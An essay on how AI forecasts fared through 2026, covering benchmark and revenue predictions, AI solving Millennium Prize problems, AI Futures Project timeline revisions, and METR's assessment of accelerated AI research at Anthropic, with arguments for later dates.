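The respondents came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Most had no more than a few years' experience in AI, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Their forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. Todd and most of the LEAP panel made their forecasts several months later, but still expected a lower score for the end of 2026 than these respondents had expected for the end of 2025.

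Epoch compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and the two groups did about equally well. The group with longer timelines was slightly ahead, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The comparison does not suggest that people with short timelines understand AI better. The group with shorter timelines tended to forecast higher scores, which turned out too high on some benchmarks and about right or too low on others.

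People who agree about scores can also disagree about what they mean. One person may think a model that solves every FrontierMath problem will soon replace researchers, while another thinks it is only good at problems with checkable answers. If both predicted the score, by Bayes' theorem the result should not change either view. A year of benchmark results therefore did little to settle when HLMI will arrive.

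Nearly all respondents underestimated revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure, but Epoch calculates that the growth rates many of them assumed would have led to at most $19.2 billion even from the correct one. Respondents also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

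### The surprise in mathematics

Forecasters made their largest mistake about mathematics. In December 2024, AI researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, according to Todd's reading of the AI Impacts survey. That was four years later than the date researchers gave in 2023. The Millennium Prize covers seven famous questions the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. In September 2026, about 28 years before the forecast date, AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

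The LEAP panel did somewhat better in August and September 2025. Its experts gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, a 20 percent chance by 2030 and a 60 percent chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

These figures are close to what one would have expected without AI. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, which implies about a 4 percent chance of a solution each year. At that rate, the chance of another solution would have been about 9 percent by the end of 2027 and 19 percent by the end of 2030. The typical expert's answers therefore implied that AI would speed mathematics up only a little, but experts disagreed widely, and a quarter of them gave AI at least an even chance by 2030.

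Experts who gave low probabilities argued that current models could only apply known techniques. AI had just reached gold-medal level in mathematical olympiads, but these experts argued that a gifted student can solve olympiad problems in an afternoon. Some also pointed out that the Clay institute waits at least two years after a solution appears before it awards a prize. They may have allowed for this delay in their forecasts, in which case their numbers understate what they expected AI to do.

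Those who gave high probabilities often relied on a January 2025 statement by DeepMind's chief executive. He said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. People later identified it as Navier–Stokes. He was right about the problem and his estimate was only a few months early, though OpenAI, not DeepMind, announced the solution. Experts with low forecasts mostly ignored such statements or dismissed them as corporate promotion, but this one turned out to be better evidence than the historical record.

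Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and coming up with truly new ideas. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted this. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

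Forecasters then revised their expectations for mathematics, but not by enough. By November, even after the Navier–Stokes solution, Metaculus forecasters had brought their date for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis forward only to about 2035, which was still about nine years away. Some of those forecasts were probably out of date.

It is much less clear that the mathematics results changed general timelines. LEAP asked about AGI in April and May, before both results, so those answers could serve as a baseline for a later survey wave. Forecasters who regard mathematics as a special case because computers can check proofs had little reason to change their timelines.

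In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in the spring of 2026, one researcher had already drawn this distinction for software. The researcher expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, about half the time, software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. The researcher's estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 rose much less, from about 15 percent to just under 30. Someone could reason about the proofs in the same way, revising forecasts about checkable work drastically and forecasts about everything else moderately.

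### Revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project offers the most detailed record of changing timelines. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves very quickly. Since then, its forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier:

| Published | Revision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later | a new model of how much AI speeds up AI research |
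| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo: late 2029 to mid-2028; Eli Lifland: early 2032 to mid-2030 | faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Lifland: January 2030 | two new forecasting methods |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

The April and August dates are for an *Automated Coder*, the milestone at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The November forecast is for a more demanding milestone, a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

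Hardly any of these revisions responded to a landmark demonstration. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes December's longer timelines more to an improved model than to new evidence. The forecasters had corrected their own calculations, so the change did not mean that AI had fallen short of their expectations.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists four reasons for moving the forecasts back towards earlier dates. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon test, and newly tested models had kept to the fast trend. The forecasters thought time horizons were doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Only the last reason resembles someone changing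 a forecast after seeing an AI system perform.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods to the old one. One extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and the other extrapolates revenue. All three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. This made Kokotajlo a little more confident, although he and his colleagues had chosen the inputs for each method and acknowledged that their choices might have leaned towards their existing views.

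A famous release can also lead people to expect slower AI progress. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a researcher writing in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. The researcher had thought it quite plausible that 2025 would bring unusually fast progress, but it had not done so by the time of writing.

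In early 2026, however, opinions shifted toward expecting faster progress. Ajeya Cotra, who had come third among the 421 AI Digest forecasters, made new predictions on January 14. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she called her predictions about software engineering much too conservative.

### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

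METR relied mainly on AECI, an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

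METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so by this guess AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This number greatly surprised the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the probability of so large a speed-up by November had been less than 4 percent.

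Five days after METR's report, Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters announced that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo had previously given only an even chance of one before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest of many reasons for the change.

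Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument is that if AI doubles the speed of overall progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than that:

1. Progress comes both from better methods and from more computing power for training. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the total.
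2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the pace of discovery depends on the square root of labor multiplied by the square root of computing power. With the same computing power, finding methods twice as fast therefore takes four times the labor, and three times as fast takes nine.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor.

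Cotra estimated a speed-up for researchers of about 10 times, with great uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times. Progress could accelerate very quickly if AI keeps improving and speeds researchers up further, which is why a doubling that sounds modest changed her forecasts and the AI Futures Project's so much.

METR's estimate is almost the opposite of a landmark demonstration, because the public couldn't watch a match or try a program, and outsiders couldn't check most of the reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

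Readers therefore had to decide how far to trust the conclusion based on who had reached it, much as outsiders in 2014 had to guess what Google had seen at DeepMind. METR is a more reliable guide than a company making an acquisition, because it published its uncertainty and had no reason to stop a rival from hiring researchers. But brief reports tend to omit such qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks.

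The timing also suggests that the Riemann proof did not prompt this revision. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts' shorter timelines in Defense One on November 19, the day before Alpöge announced the proof. The Navier–Stokes solution came earlier and may have contributed. But the forecasting methods that Lifland and colleagues list in their summary extrapolate measures of how well AI does research and how much it helps researchers, and none relies on solved mathematical problems.

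Their revision may have gone too far, because one of their methods treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. It keeps only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and gives a median of February 2027. Suppose a forecaster thinks a speed-up that large has a 4 percent chance of being real, and that a report like METR's is ten times as likely if it is real as if it isn't. After seeing the report, the forecaster should raise that chance to about 29 percent, so a smaller speed-up would still be more likely.

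In their defence, a surprise this large is also a reason to distrust the model that gave it such a low probability. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors, though they doubted that any errors would overturn the main conclusions.

### The case for later dates

The acceleration is uncertain. When METR included models from other developers in its analysis, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less specialised for benchmarks than those of its rivals. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration never happened. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four broader measures of AI ability. Three showed faster progress around the time that companies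 began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration.

Reports from staff are also weak evidence, because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. A METR study, which Lifland and colleagues cite, found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who rely on AI were less willing to take part. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated a speed-up of about four times, and enthusiasm probably explains part of the difference.

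Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers METR's central finding significant but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch makes the same criticism of RE-Bench, whose tasks give quick feedback and seldom require doing several things at once. Real AI research involves millions of lines of code and choices whose value may not be clear for months. If judgement about what to try next improves more slowly than coding, it will limit the whole process. Halstead thinks the honesty and reliability of AI systems could also become a bottleneck.

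In August, Lifland allowed for such problems by setting his dates later than his model's. The full text of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of good training data. He had made the same kind of adjustment to an earlier model's forecast for superhuman coding, moving it from December 2028 to 2030, and he still considered 2030 more accurate. In August he also left a 10 percent chance that an Automated Coder would not arrive until after October 2070.

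Experts disagree about whether automated research would cause explosive growth. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff of leading AI companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the interviews are better evidence of what the arguments are than of how many researchers accept them.

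Of the 25 people interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve their best coding and research systems for internal use. If they are right, public demonstrations will show less of what AI can do, and sceptics who wait for a convincing demonstration may recognise progress late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) partly supports this concern. It found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

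The 2027 date is earlier than the LEAP experts' 2050 partly because the two milestones are defined differently. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to master one kind of work, while LEAP's AGI must outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the last occupation in which AI does so. The AI Futures Project expects the first to lead to the second within a year or two, whereas the typical LEAP expert seemed in the spring to expect decades of further work.

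The shorter forecast can be checked in the coming year, much sooner than the longer one. But the AI Futures Project's forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. If companies or governments do slow it, and no Superhuman AI Researcher has arrived by the end of 2027, people could disagree about whether the forecast was wrong.
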